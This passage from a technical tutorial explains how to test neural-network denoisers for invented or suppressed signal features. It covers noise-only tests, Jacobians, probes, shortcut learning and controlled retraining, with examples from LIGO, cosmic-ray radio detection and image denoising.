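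The bias also appeared when the images contained real molecules. Balanov and colleagues trained Topaz on ribosomes and applied it to very noisy images of the enzyme beta-galactosidase. The reconstruction had ribosome-like features, and its correlation with the true shape was 0.08, compared with 0.24 when Topaz was trained on beta-galactosidase.

### The noise-only test

An engineer who aligns a denoiser's outputs to a known pattern, or keeps only those that resemble it, may find the pattern even if the network is sound. The noise-only test therefore uses every output as it is:

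1. Collect many recordings that contain only noise, for example from an empty sample holder, and denoise them.
2. Measure the size of each output, such as the square root of its summed squares, and its correlation with the familiar patterns. Then average all the outputs without aligning them.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, and set the threshold at the size that only this fraction of the noise-only outputs exceeds.
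4. Keep the threshold fixed and measure how often recordings that do contain a signal exceed it.

Step 2 needs to measure both the size and the shape of the outputs, because size alone can make a template matcher look far better than a restorer. At a noise level of 0.5, the Gaussian restorer leaves half the noise in every blank recording, so its outputs have a size of about 2.5. The ideal template matcher's median output has a size of only 0.06, but its outputs average to the three-peak pattern at 17% of its true height, while the restorer's average to zero. If the engineer tries many patterns or shifts and takes the best correlation, they also need to do this for the raw noise as a comparison, since the best of many matches is positive even for noise.

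Measuring a rare false-alarm rate takes many recordings. With 100,000 blank recordings, about 100 exceed a threshold set for one false alarm in 1,000, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. If none of $N$ independent recordings exceeds a threshold, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/N$, at 95% confidence.

### Noise-only examples in training

Adding blank recordings to the training data, with zeros as their targets, discourages false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the ideal MSE output for the three-peak pattern. The table shows the output's height at position 20 when the noise is drawn with standard deviation 0.5 but happens to be zero throughout the recording.

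| Share of blank training recordings | Output for a blank recording | Output for the three-peak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Without blank examples, the ideal denoiser returns the full pattern for every recording, because every training signal was that pattern. Adding more blank examples makes it output less when a recording contains only noise, but also shrinks real patterns slightly. It doesn't help recover an unfamiliar peak at position 65, where all three denoisers return zero.

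Raha and Kumar tested the same three shares of noise-only examples when they trained denoisers on simulated black-hole mergers. They used the smallest of their five networks, a recurrent network with about 243,000 parameters. Its lowest mean squared error on validation data was 0.00568 with no noise-only examples, 0.00391 with 30% and 0.00401 with 50%. They conclude that a network trained without noise-only examples tends to invent signal-like features. They suggest that with 50%, each pass through the data includes too few different mergers, and the network learns to suppress too much.

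The validation error supports this explanation only indirectly, because it does not measure invention separately. Counting false alarms from each of the three networks would test it directly. The validation errors at 30% and 50% also differ by less than 3%, and a different random start might reverse their order.

Raha and Kumar then trained all five networks on data in which 30% of the examples contained only noise. A network with separate branches for different frequency bands had the lowest validation error, 0.00115. A U-Net, a common design for image processing, came second at 0.00126 with three times as many parameters. The other three had errors of 0.00137, 0.00191 and 0.00391, the last from the small recurrent network.

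### A day of real detector noise

Raha and Kumar tested the best of the five networks on 24 hours of real noise from the LIGO detector at Hanford, which they cut into two-second segments. They measured the size of the network's output over one second of each segment, on a scale where perfect suppression gives 0 and simulated mergers average about 17.

The median over 43,083 segments was 0.046, but the mean was 1.21, about 26 times as large. A few enormous outputs explain most of the difference. The largest, 13,502.6, adds 0.31 to the mean, a quarter of the total, and accounts for about two thirds of the variance. The median describes a typical segment but misses the false alarms, since it would barely change if the largest output were a million. The mean alone makes the network seem much noisier than it usually is. The upper percentiles are more informative, with 5% of the outputs above 2.17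 and 1% above 4.18.

The extreme outputs came almost entirely from glitches. In two of Raha and Kumar's examples, the output peaked within about 5 milliseconds of the recorded glitch and kept 56% to 61% of the recording's power. In two typical segments, it kept less than a millionth of the power. The large outputs were therefore false alarms in a search for mergers, but the network had not invented them, because the disturbances were in the recordings.

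The false-alarm rates show how this affects detection. The last column gives the share of simulated mergers, with SNRs from 10 to 30, whose output reached the threshold. Each range covers three kinds of black-hole spin.

| Threshold on output size | False alarms per day | Mergers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 327 | 99.6–100% |
| 10 | 166 | 88.5–90.3% |
| 20 | 90 | 29.2–33.5% |
| 30 | 70 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 30 misses every merger but still lets through a fifth of the false alarms, because the strongest glitches produce larger outputs than the mergers. Output size alone cannot separate the two, so a search would also have to check the shape of the output or require a matching signal in a second detector. Raha and Kumar present the result as a reason for further study, not as a working search method.

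### Separate thresholds for raw and denoised data

A denoiser usually shrinks noise, so the same detection threshold gives different false-alarm rates before and after denoising. Lai, Macias and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Deep-Learning Denoising of Radio Signals for Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic-Ray Detection* by setting separate thresholds for the original and denoised signals. Their network removes noise from the short radio pulses that antennas receive when a cosmic ray strikes the atmosphere. They trained it on simulated recordings, with an L1 loss on the waveform and on the strengths and phases of its frequencies. During training, they moved the pulses to random positions so that the network could not rely on a fixed location.

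Lai and colleagues made noise-only recordings by masking the pulse in each simulated recording and assembling a new recording from the rest. They set each threshold to give one false alarm per 1,000 noise-only recordings, then applied it to recordings with pulses. Denoising increased the share of pulses detected, most of all for pulses near the limit of detection. The simulated noise was broadband and Gaussian, without the human-made interference that real antennas pick up, so the test included nothing comparable to LIGO's glitches. This false-alarm rate is also high for continuous use. Each recording lasts less than a microsecond, so a single antenna running the test continuously would raise more than a thousand false alarms a second.

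Detection improved, but the pulse heights were still inaccurate. In the raw recordings, the peak of a weak pulse was too high on average, because taking a maximum tends to pick out upward noise fluctuations, much as alignment does. After denoising, the measured heights of the weakest pulses were too low. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for this bias before using the heights to estimate a cosmic ray's energy.

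For diamond sensors, noise-only recordings would test whether a network invents oscillations that could be mistaken for signs of atomic nuclei. Shang and Fuchs (2026), in *Fast Single Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Ramsey Characterization using a Physics-Informed Neural Network*, denoise the light from single defects in diamond. The brightness of this light oscillates in a way that reveals nearby nuclei. They trained a network on simulations and then adapted it with a small amount of real data. The adapted network reduced the median error from 2.26 to 0.98 for one defect, from 1.86 to 1.25 for a second, and only from 1.90 to 1.86 for a third.

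These errors come from recordings that contain an oscillation, so they cannot show whether the network would produce one from noise. There is some reason to check, because the version trained only on simulations had an error of 3.39 on the second defect, nearly twice that of the raw recording, and its errors on real data hardly changed when the input became cleaner. This could mean that the output depends too much on training and too little on the recording. Adding blank examples to the training would require a small change, because Shang and Fuchs scale each training pair by the range of its clean signal, which is zero for a flat signal.

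### Why a quiet output does not prove restoration

A good template matcher also outputs almost nothing when given only noise. At a noise level of 0.03, a blank recording practically never resembles the three-peak pattern, and the ideal matcher's output is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The matcher therefore passes any noise-only test, even though it deletes unfamiliar peaks and adds familiar ones that are missing. Blank recordings cannot reveal that it adds peaks, because it fills in a pattern only when enough of the pattern is present.

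High detection at a fixed false-alarm rate does not prove that a network restores signals either. At a noise level of 0.5 and one false alarm per 1,000 recordings, a threshold on the raw recording's highest point detects the three-peak pattern 1.4% of the time, compared with 25% for a threshold on the ideal matcher's output. The improvement comes entirely from knowing the pattern. The noise-only test should be run alongside the added-signal test, because a network that always returns zeros passes the noise-only test perfectly despite failing the added-signal test completely.

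### When hallucination is unavoidable

Some hallucinations come from the recording, not from a fault in the network. Suppose noise can change a value by at most 0.2 and the clean value is either 0 or 0.3. A recorded value of 0.15 is compatible with both. A denoiser that returns 0.3 invents a peak when the true value is 0, and one that returns 0 deletes a peak when the true value is 0.3. Returning 0.15 limits the error to 0.15 in both cases, but the clean signal never has that value.

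*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of this conflict. For each recording, it considers the set of all realistic signals that could have produced it, given a limit on the size of the noise. The diameter of this set is the greatest distance between any two of its signals, which is 0.3 in the example. No method can guarantee an error smaller than half the diameter.

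Iagaru and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a method adds a false detail to a signal exactly when it is too accurate on signals that really have that detail. In the example, a denoiser that always recovers the 0.3 peak to within 0.1 must return at least 0.2 for a recorded value of 0.15, so it invents a peak of at least 0.2 when the true value behind that recording is 0. Iagaru and colleagues also show that a method will add some small false details if its output changes too little with the noise, or if its outputs always fit the recording and vary too little.

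If a method's outputs are always realistic and fit the recording to within the noise, there is also an upper limit on the size of any false detail it can add, equal to the greatest diameter over all recordings. For a denoiser, that diameter is at most twice the limit on the noise. In a 100-point recording with noise of 0.03, the total size of the noise is almost always below 0.4, so a false detail can be no larger than 0.8. The method therefore cannot invent the whole three-peak pattern, which has a size of 1.2, but it could still invent a single peak of 0.3. At a noise level of 0.5, the total size of the noise is about 5, and the limit of about 10 is too high to rule out any false detail of interest.

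All of this depends on which signals count as realistic. Iagaru and colleagues note that the set of realistic signals often consists of the training and validation examples. If none of these examples has a peak at position 65, the theory assumes such a peak cannot occur, so its guarantees do not cover a recording that contains one.

### Detecting hallucinations without the true signal

In practice, nobody has the clean signal to compare the output with, and a visual check can mislead. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of a network that speeds up brain scans. In 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, image quality was as good as or better than in standard scans, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts, some of which could be mistaken for disease.

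Their own algorithms use a sample of realistic signals to estimate the diameter for a given recording, which indicates how large an error any method might have to make on that recording. They prove that the estimate converges to the true diameter if the sample covers the possibilities well enough. A large diameter means that the recording leaves room for invented details, but it does not show that a particular peak is false. A second algorithm assesses the details that a particular method reconstructs.

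Other detectors use a generative model to produce many reconstructions of the same recording and flag the places where they differ. Iagaru and colleagues caution that this works only if the model's outputs stay within the true range of signals. Otherwise, a hallucination may appear in every reconstruction and look certain.

Suppose a recording with noise of 0.03 has peaks at positions 20, 50 and 65, and the model has learned only the three-peak pattern and blank signals. Every reconstruction then has peaks at 20, 50 and 80. Because the reconstructions agree perfectly, the detector flags neither the invented peak at 80 nor the missing one at 65. Subtracting the output from the recording exposes both errors, because it leaves −0.3 at position 80 and the spike of 0.5 at position 65.

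## Inspecting the function the network has learned

The tests so far need only the denoiser's inputs and outputs. An engineer who has the network itself can also examine the values in its inner layers and compute its derivatives, which describe how the output responds to every point of a recording at once.

### The Jacobian

The Jacobian is the table of how much each output point changes when each input point changes slightly. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $J_{ij}=\partial F_i/\partial y_j$, so for a small change $\delta$ in the recording,

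$$F(y+\delta)\approx F(y)+J\delta.$$

Row 65 lists how strongly each recorded value affects the output at position 65, and column 65 lists how strongly the recorded value at position 65 affects each output point. Deep-learning software computes one row per backward pass through the network, so computing every row for a 100-point denoiser takes 100 passes.

The change $\delta$ can also be a whole shape, such as a peak several points wide. If the Jacobian turns a shape into a multiple of itself, the shape is an eigenvector and the multiple is its eigenvalue. The denoiser lets through small changes along the shapes with the largest eigenvalues, which are the main directions of the Jacobian, and removes small changes along shapes with an eigenvalue of zero.

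For the ideal MSE denoiser under white Gaussian noise, the Jacobian has a simple meaning. The ideal output is the mean of the possible clean signals, each weighted by its probability in training times $\exp(-|y-x|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Raising $y_j$ slightly changes the logarithm of this weight at the rate $(x_j-y_j)/\sigma^2$, which favours signals with a large value at $j$. Differentiating the weighted mean gives

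$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial y_j}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i(x_j-y_j)\mid y]-\mathbb{E}[x_i\mid y]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j-y_j\mid y]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j\mid y)}{\sigma^2},$$

because the terms with $y_j$ cancel. The covariance describes the uncertainty about the clean signal that remains once the recording is known. An ideal denoiser therefore responds to a recorded value only if the training signals leave some doubt about what the clean signal is.

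Suppose again that the signal is either the three-peak pattern $s$, with probability $w$ given the recording, or zero. Its covariance is $w(1-w)\,ss^\top$, so

$$J=\frac{w(1-w)}{\sigma^2}\,ss^\top.$$

Every column of the Jacobian is a multiple of $s$, so the matrix has rank one. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is $w(1-w)|s|^2/\sigma^2$. For the noiseless four-peak recording with $\sigma=0.5$, this is $0.948\times0.052\times1.45/0.25\approx0.29$. The table gives the Jacobian's entries at the four peaks.

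| Output position | Input at 20 | Input at 50 | Input at 65 | Input at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.198 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.059 |
| 50 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.018 |

Column 65 is zero, so a small change in the unfamiliar peak has no effect on the output. In the bottom row, which covers the familiar peaks, the output at position 80 depends more than three times as strongly on the value recorded at 20 as on the value recorded at 80. For any recording, the Gaussian restorer's Jacobian has 0.5 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

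### Image denoisers without additive constants

This way of analysing trained denoisers comes from work on photographs. Many convolutional networks add a constant in each layer and use rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero. Near any one input, such a network outputs $Jy+b$, where $b$ collects the effect of the constants. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues removed all the constants in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019). The output is then exactly $Jy$, so the Jacobian $J$ describes the whole output as well as small changes in it.

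The change also let the networks denoise at noise levels absent from training. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, a bias-free network trained with noise of 0 to 10 still denoised well at 90. The ordinary version failed at that level, and its $b$ grew sharply outside the training range. Mohan and colleagues found the same pattern in four network designs. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the idea to a more modern network for colour images.

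Each row of these Jacobians computed a local average. Its weights added up to one and covered a fairly uniform area around the pixel without crossing edges, and this area grew with the noise. Changing the input along most directions had almost no effect on the output. For 40-by-40-pixel images, which have 1,600 dimensions, the effective number of directions the network preserved fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The clean image lay almost entirely within those directions.

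A Jacobian with few main directions therefore does not by itself indicate template matching. An engineer also needs to check whether those directions contain the unfamiliar feature, separately from the rest of the signal. In the four-peak example, the single direction $s$ contains 85% of the whole signal's summed squares, but none of the peak at 65.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) plots the directions for bias-free denoisers and derives the covariance formula above to interpret them. In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the directions were wave-like patterns that followed the contours of the input face and filled its smooth areas. In a network trained on one face at varying brightness, the leading direction was almost identical to that face. So removing the constants does not prevent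 template matching. For example, the function $(s\cdot y)\,s/|s|^2$ needs no constants, and it deletes the peak at 65.

Trained networks also let through some patterns that the ideal denoiser would remove. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a disk that varied in only five ways: its horizontal and vertical position, its size, and the brightness of the disk and of the background. At low noise, the ideal Jacobian has five directions with eigenvalues well above zero. The network preserved these five directions, but it also preserved wave-like patterns along the disk's edge and in the background, and so let some noise through. These extra patterns might help preserve an unfamiliar signal that resembles them, though the experiment did not test this. They also depend on the network's design. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence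 of wave-like patterns in convolutional denoisers, but not in a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image directly.

### When the Jacobian misleads

The Jacobian gives the slope at one recording, whereas the added-signal test measures the effect of a whole peak. The two are related by

$$g=\frac{1}{h}\int_0^h J_{jj}(y+t\,e_j)\,dt,$$

where $e_j$ is a single-point peak of height 1 at position $j$. The gain $g$ is thus the average slope as the peak grows from nothing to height $h$. The same holds for a whole pattern. For the template matcher at a noise level of 0.5, the eigenvalue is 0.29 for a blank recording, rises to 1.45 when the pattern is at half height, and returns to 0.29 at full height. Its average is 0.90, the gain that the added-signal test gives. Anyone who looked only at the full pattern would conclude that the matcher removes most of it.

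At a noise level of 0.03 the slope changes far more abruptly. The eigenvalue is almost zero for both the blank recording and the full pattern, but about 403 at half height. The network's output switches from nothing to the full pattern between the two ends, but checking the slope only at those ends would suggest that the network ignores its input. Mohan and colleagues similarly warn that their interpretations are "very local", because a small change in the image can switch units on or off, which changes the Jacobian.

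A zero column can also be harmless. The crude restorer described at the start keeps every value above 0.15. Column 65 of its Jacobian is zero when the recording has only the three familiar peaks, but the diagonal entry in that column is 1 when the recording also has a peak of 0.5 at position 65. The engineer should therefore compute the Jacobian with the unfamiliar peak already in the recording, and repeat this for several peak heights and noise draws.

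Using the Jacobian to estimate the error is also risky. For an ideal denoiser, $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the eigenvalues equals the expected squared error, but only if the recording comes from the training distribution. For the template matcher at the four-peak recording, this formula gives an expected total squared error of 0.07, while the true error is 0.25, nearly all of it from the missing peak. The estimate is low because no training signal had a peak at 65.

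A trained network only approximates the ideal function, and its Jacobian can differ greatly from the ideal one even when the outputs nearly match. Still, the Jacobian covers every position at once, so it can reveal a blind spot that nobody thought to test. The added-signal test can then measure how much of a real peak the network loses there.

### What the inner layers represent

The Jacobian describes the whole network without separating its layers. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) examines the layers inside a denoiser trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. This denoiser is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages, processes it in a middle block, and enlarges it again. Each layer has many channels, each showing where a learned feature occurs in the image. The researchers averaged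 each channel over the image to find which features were present.

In the shrinking half, activity spread over a larger share of the channels. From the middle block onwards, it became concentrated in fewer. This suggests that the network starts to remove noise there by suppressing channels that mostly carry it. Some of the middle block's 512 channels responded to most images, while others responded only to particular content, such as rectangular lattices, dog faces or a bird on a branch.

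The network may still be able to output unfamiliar things, even though its specialised channels look like stored templates. A denoiser can use a learned pattern to identify which details are probably real, then take those details from the recording. In this design, connections that bypass the middle block carry finer features from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

The channels influence what the network produces. The team adjusted images of pure noise until their channel averages in the middle block matched those of a chosen photograph. The noise level stayed the same, but the denoised output contained large structures from the photograph. Ordinary noise would rarely have this effect. Searching for noise that does can therefore reveal false structures that a test on random blank recordings misses, but it does not measure how often they occur.

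### Inputs that trigger a detection

Looking at the weights may be enough to understand a single-layer detector. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters*, built a one-layer network for handwritten digits whose ten filters were the average images of the ten digits. It recognised 57% of test digits before any training and 90% afterwards. Printing such filters shows what they match. In a deep network, the weights of one layer mean little without the others, so researchers search for inputs that produce a confident answer.

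Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks*, examined what a network had learned when trained to detect gravitational waves. They had trained the 12-block network on real LIGO noise, with simulated black-hole mergers added to some of the recordings. It found about 89% of the simulated mergers in the test data and gave a false alarm about every 20 minutes. They then took three seconds of noise and specified an output that would indicate a merger at one moment. They kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to change the recording until the network gave that output. The difference between the final and original recordings was the "signal" that had triggered the network.

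Some of these signals were chirps, oscillations that grow faster and stronger as in a real merger, but others looked nothing like a chirp. The search also succeeded under constraints that made the input physically absurd, such as requiring the recording never to be negative, or to be zero for a quarter of a second around the supposed merger.

A detector that adds up evidence can make up for a missing piece with more of the rest, so a search that succeeds under a constraint does not always reveal a fault. For the three-peak matched filter, the gradient always points along the template $s$, so an unconstrained search from a blank recording adds a scaled copy of it. If the value at position 20 must stay zero, the search can still reach the threshold of 0.725 with peaks of 0.97 at position 50 and 0.48 at position 80. The unconstrained signals that did not resemble chirps are more worrying, because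 nothing prevented the search from finding a chirp.

Gebhard and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained examples might never occur in real data. They call for a study of how likely such inputs are to arise by chance, which would show whether these inputs affect the false-alarm rate. The standard matched-filter search has some protection against them because it also checks whether each candidate's shape is consistent with the template used to find it.

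### Frequencies that suffice for a class

Another kind of search removes parts of the input and checks whether the network can still give the right answer. A small set of the frequencies in an image may identify its class by texture alone. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) calls such a set a frequency shortcut. The search method divides the frequency spectrum into large patches and tries many random combinations. It keeps those that give the lowest classification loss for a class, then repeats the search within them using smaller patches. Each stage keeps 60% of the patches, so about 5% of the frequencies remain after six stages.

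The team tested a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of each class's test images that the classifier still recognised from the selected 5%. An earlier method, which measures the importance of one frequency at a time, often missed combinations that were sufficient.

| Class | Combined search | One frequency at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 0.98 | 0.80 |
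| Ox | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Airliner | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Frog | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Container ship | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Zebra | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hummingbird | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Truck | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Golden retriever | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Wagon | 0 | 0 |

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the most extreme case was "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 94% of window screens from the selected frequencies but only 66% from the full images, so the other frequencies made its answers worse. Both rates count only images of window screens, so the 94% could also mean that the filtering makes every image look like a window screen. Applying the same filter to images of other classes and counting how many the network labels "window screen" would test this.

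Even when a few features are enough for a network to recognize a pattern, it may also use others. In the four-peak example, the peak at position 20 alone gives a matched-filter sum of 1.0, which is above the threshold, but the filter also uses the peaks at 50 and 80. Wang and colleagues found this in a compact transformer called CCT. It relied on frequency shortcuts more than their other three ImageNet models did, but it still did better on full images than on filtered ones, even for the classes with the strongest shortcuts.

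The shortcuts did harm on some tests but not on others. Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on new photographs and on photographs with added noise or blur, which mostly preserve texture. They had lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, where the texture is different. A test on corrupted photographs could therefore make a classifier that depends on texture look robust.

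### Which layers hold a shortcut

If a shortcut sat in one layer, an engineer could repair only that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localized in this way by dividing image classifiers into six blocks. In one task, the photographs had a handwritten digit blended into the corner. The digit was random in the clean training data but almost always matched the class in the skewed data. A ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of clean test images after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training.

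Hybrid networks, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data, were trained to trace the source of the extra 21 percentage points of error. Training only the fifth block on clean data removed 66% of the extra errors, and training only the fourth removed 46%. The shares for all six blocks add up to 144% because they overlap. When only one block was trained on skewed data, it caused at most 5% of the extra errors, because the clean blocks compensated for it. The shortcut therefore arose from the blocks' combined effect.

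The blocks nevertheless had different roles. Earlier blocks mostly made the shortcut available, and later ones mostly stopped using the features that identify the object. Training only the final layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors across three data sets and four network designs, so the layers before it had kept most of the useful information. The shortcut's position also varied with the task. The networks encoded the digit mainly in the middle blocks, but a correlation between gender and hair colour mainly in the fifth. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that repairs aimed at particular layers need to be specific to the data set and the network.

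### Whether a readable shortcut is still in use

A shortcut can remain in a network's features without affecting its answers. Researchers often look for one with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the shortcut from those features. But a probe doesn't show whether the network's final layer uses the information. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) changes the features and observes the effect on the final layer's output.

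One data set has pictures of small and big dogs. In training, small dogs are usually indoors and big dogs outdoors, so the setting is a shortcut for size. Within each size class, the test finds the direction in feature space that separates indoor from outdoor pictures. It then triples each picture's deviation from the class average along that direction and passes the result to the unchanged final layer. If the network makes more mistakes that match the setting, such as labeling a small dog as big when it is outdoors, it can still use the shortcut.

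Lu and Ji applied this to classifiers given various treatments against shortcuts. A probe could identify the setting within each size class 95.1% of the time without treatment and 95.2% on average with it, so the treatments had removed almost none of this information from the features. The treatments differed in the restoration test, however. For GroupDRO, which trains for the worst-performing group, accuracy on that group fell by 10.8 percentage points and the shortcut error rate fell by 4.3. For a method adapted from machine unlearning, which aims to remove learned information, accuracy fell by 45.8 points and the shortcut error rate rose by 44.4. When Lu and Ji amplified random directions instead, accuracy fell by less than one point.

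The size of the drop in accuracy depends on how the test defines the direction. Lu and Ji remove half of the direction's overlap with the difference between the classes, to avoid disturbing the class information. On pictures of faces, the average drop was 38.7 points when they removed none of the overlap and 1.9 points when they removed all of it. A small drop can also mean that accuracy was already low. An untreated bird classifier lost only 7.3 points, but its accuracy had started at 11.8%, and its shortcut errors rose by 35.9 points. Lu and Ji caution that a different, nonlinear change to the features might reactivate a shortcut that their test does not.

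A probe can help find where a denoiser loses the peak at position 65. The engineer adds the peak to half of a set of recordings and trains the probe to detect it from the values in an inner layer. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, that layer still contains information about the peak, and a later part of the network discards it. If the probe fails, an earlier layer may have removed the peak, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

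## Finding the cause by retraining with one thing changed

To find out whether the training loss or the training signals cause a denoiser to suppress an unfamiliar peak, an engineer has to retrain the same network, changing only one of them at a time. A test can show that the denoiser suppresses the peak, and a probe can show where in the network the peak disappears, but neither shows the cause.

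### The four-version comparison

Suppose an engineer trained the faulty network with MSE on a narrow set of signals, such as the three-peak pattern and blank recordings. For the comparison, the engineer needs a second loss and a varied set of signals, such as peaks of random heights at random positions. Pairing each loss with each set gives four versions of the network.

1. Keep the network design, the noise, the number of recordings and the number of training steps the same in all four. Tune the learning rate separately for each loss, because losses differ in scale.
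2. Train each version from several random starts.
3. Measure the gains of familiar and unfamiliar peaks with the added-signal test, using the same recordings for every version.

It helps to test two unfamiliar peaks. One could be the peak at position 65, which is in the varied set but not the narrow one. The other should be of a kind that neither set contains, such as a much broader peak, to check whether the benefit extends beyond the kinds of peak in the varied set.

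The table shows six possible patterns, with made-up gains for the unfamiliar peak. The familiar gain is about 0.9 throughout.

| MSE, narrow set | New loss, narrow set | MSE, varied set | New loss, varied set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | The training signals caused the fault |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | The loss caused the fault |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Each contributed separately |
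| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Only changing both removes the fault |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Changing either removes the fault |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The cause lies elsewhere |

The joint effect of loss and signals is the benefit of the new loss on the varied set minus its benefit on the narrow set:

$$(g_{\text{new, varied}}-g_{\text{MSE, varied}})-(g_{\text{new, narrow}}-g_{\text{MSE, narrow}}).$$

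It is zero when each contributes separately, 0.7 when only changing both works, and −0.7 when either change is enough.

If the new loss restores the peak even with the narrow training set, the engineer should repeat the test at other noise levels. The improvement may be unreliable, because keeping the peak cannot have lowered the loss on that set.

In some cases, the theory of ideal outputs predicts a joint effect of the training set and the loss. Suppose every point in the varied set has a 3% chance of holding a peak of height 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation 0.2. The new loss is MSE with a weight of 10 wherever the clean signal has a peak. With the narrow set, the ideal output at position 65 is zero under both losses, because no training signal has a peak there. With the varied set, the average gain is 0.44 under plain MSE and 0.66 under the weighted loss.

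Two losses can also give the same average gain but restore the peak differently. In the same example, L1 and MSE both give an average gain of 0.44. But the ideal L1 network returns the whole peak in about 44% of recordings and nothing in the rest, while the MSE network returns a fraction of the peak that varies between recordings. The engineer should therefore also check how much the gain varies across recordings.

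Each version needs several random starts because networks trained in the same way can still differ. With five starts per version and a standard deviation of 0.1 between starts, the standard error is 0.06 for the difference between two versions and 0.09 for the joint effect. A joint effect below about 0.18 could be due to chance.

When all four versions fail, the engineer should check the data processing before blaming the network. *Noise2Noise Revisited* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-processing error in an early draft of the study. The team had trained the networks on greyscale photographs and tested them on colour ones, so every network stayed near 22 decibels (dB) whatever its loss, design or training time. The networks appeared to need more training.

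### A comparison of losses and training data

The corrected study is close to the four-version design. Shang and colleagues used the Noise2Noise method to train one U-Net design with five losses and two sets of noisy pairs. The first set had 400 photographs with artificial Gaussian noise, and the second had pairs of real smartphone shots of 128 scenes. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels for MSE and L1 on new smartphone photographs and on other photographs with strong Gaussian noise (standard deviation 50 on the 0–255 scale).

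| Training pairs | Loss | Smartphone noise | Strong Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | – | 23.7 | 14.9 |
| Artificial noise | MSE | 26.5 | 26.6 |
| Artificial noise | L1 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Smartphone shots | MSE | 34.5 | 21.0 |
| Smartphone shots | L1 | 34.6 | 11.2 |

On smartphone noise, changing the training pairs improved results by 8 to 9 dB, while changing the loss changed them by less than 1 dB. On strong Gaussian noise, the effect of the loss depended heavily on the training pairs. L1 was slightly better than MSE after training on artificial noise but almost 10 dB worse after training on smartphone shots, where its output was worse than the unprocessed photograph and 19% of the output values were at the limits of the brightness range. Two losses that act like L1 for large errors and like MSE for small ones avoided this failure, scoring 20.1 and 20.4 dB.

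The evidence for the collapse comes from one random start per loss. For the smartphone test, Shang and colleagues used three, and the ranking of the losses changed from start to start.

They also tested which part of the training data mattered, since the two sets differed in both scenes and noise. They trained another MSE network on smartphone scenes with artificial noise, and it reached 31.5 dB. By this comparison, about 5 dB of the improvement came from the scenes and 3 dB from the noise. The split might have been different if they had changed the noise first, and training a network on the original scenes with smartphone noise would test this.

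These tests included unfamiliar scenes and noise. But the scores are averages over whole photographs, so they do not measure the gain of any individual unfamiliar feature.

### Squared error against absolute error

Music-recognition apps identify a song from the strongest peaks in its spectrogram. Akesbi (2022), in *Audio Denoising for Robust Audio Fingerprinting*, trained a U-Net on 39,098 pairs of clean and noisy spectrograms to remove background noise before an app extracts these peaks. Changing the loss from squared error to L1 raised precision, the share of extracted peaks that were genuine, from 32.1% to 35.8%. It lowered recall, the share of genuine peaks that the app found, from 37.6% to 34.9%. With a second network design, precision also rose and recall also fell, but by smaller amounts.

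The L1 network may have higher precision and lower recall because it removes faint, doubtful peaks that the squared-error network leaves, some of which the app then extracts. This may be a better explanation than Akesbi's suggestion that squared error makes tall peaks harder to reconstruct. However, the L1 network came from the 17th pass through the data and the squared-error network from the sixth, so training time may also have contributed to the difference. The test music came from the same collection as the training music and included no unfamiliar kinds of signal.

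Absolute error (L1) also seems to reduce false detections of cosmic rays. Benoit-Lévy, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising radio pulses from air showers using machine-learning methods*, trained a network on 138,769 pairs of noisy and clean recordings. They chose L1 because it "significantly decreases the rate of false reconstruction" compared with MSE, but they give no figures for MSE. With L1, 1.4% of noise-only recordings on one antenna axis and 1.1% on another exceeded the lower of two detection thresholds, and none exceeded the higher one. The test noise came from real antennas, but the test pulses came from the same simulations as the training pulses, so this study did not test unfamiliar signals either.

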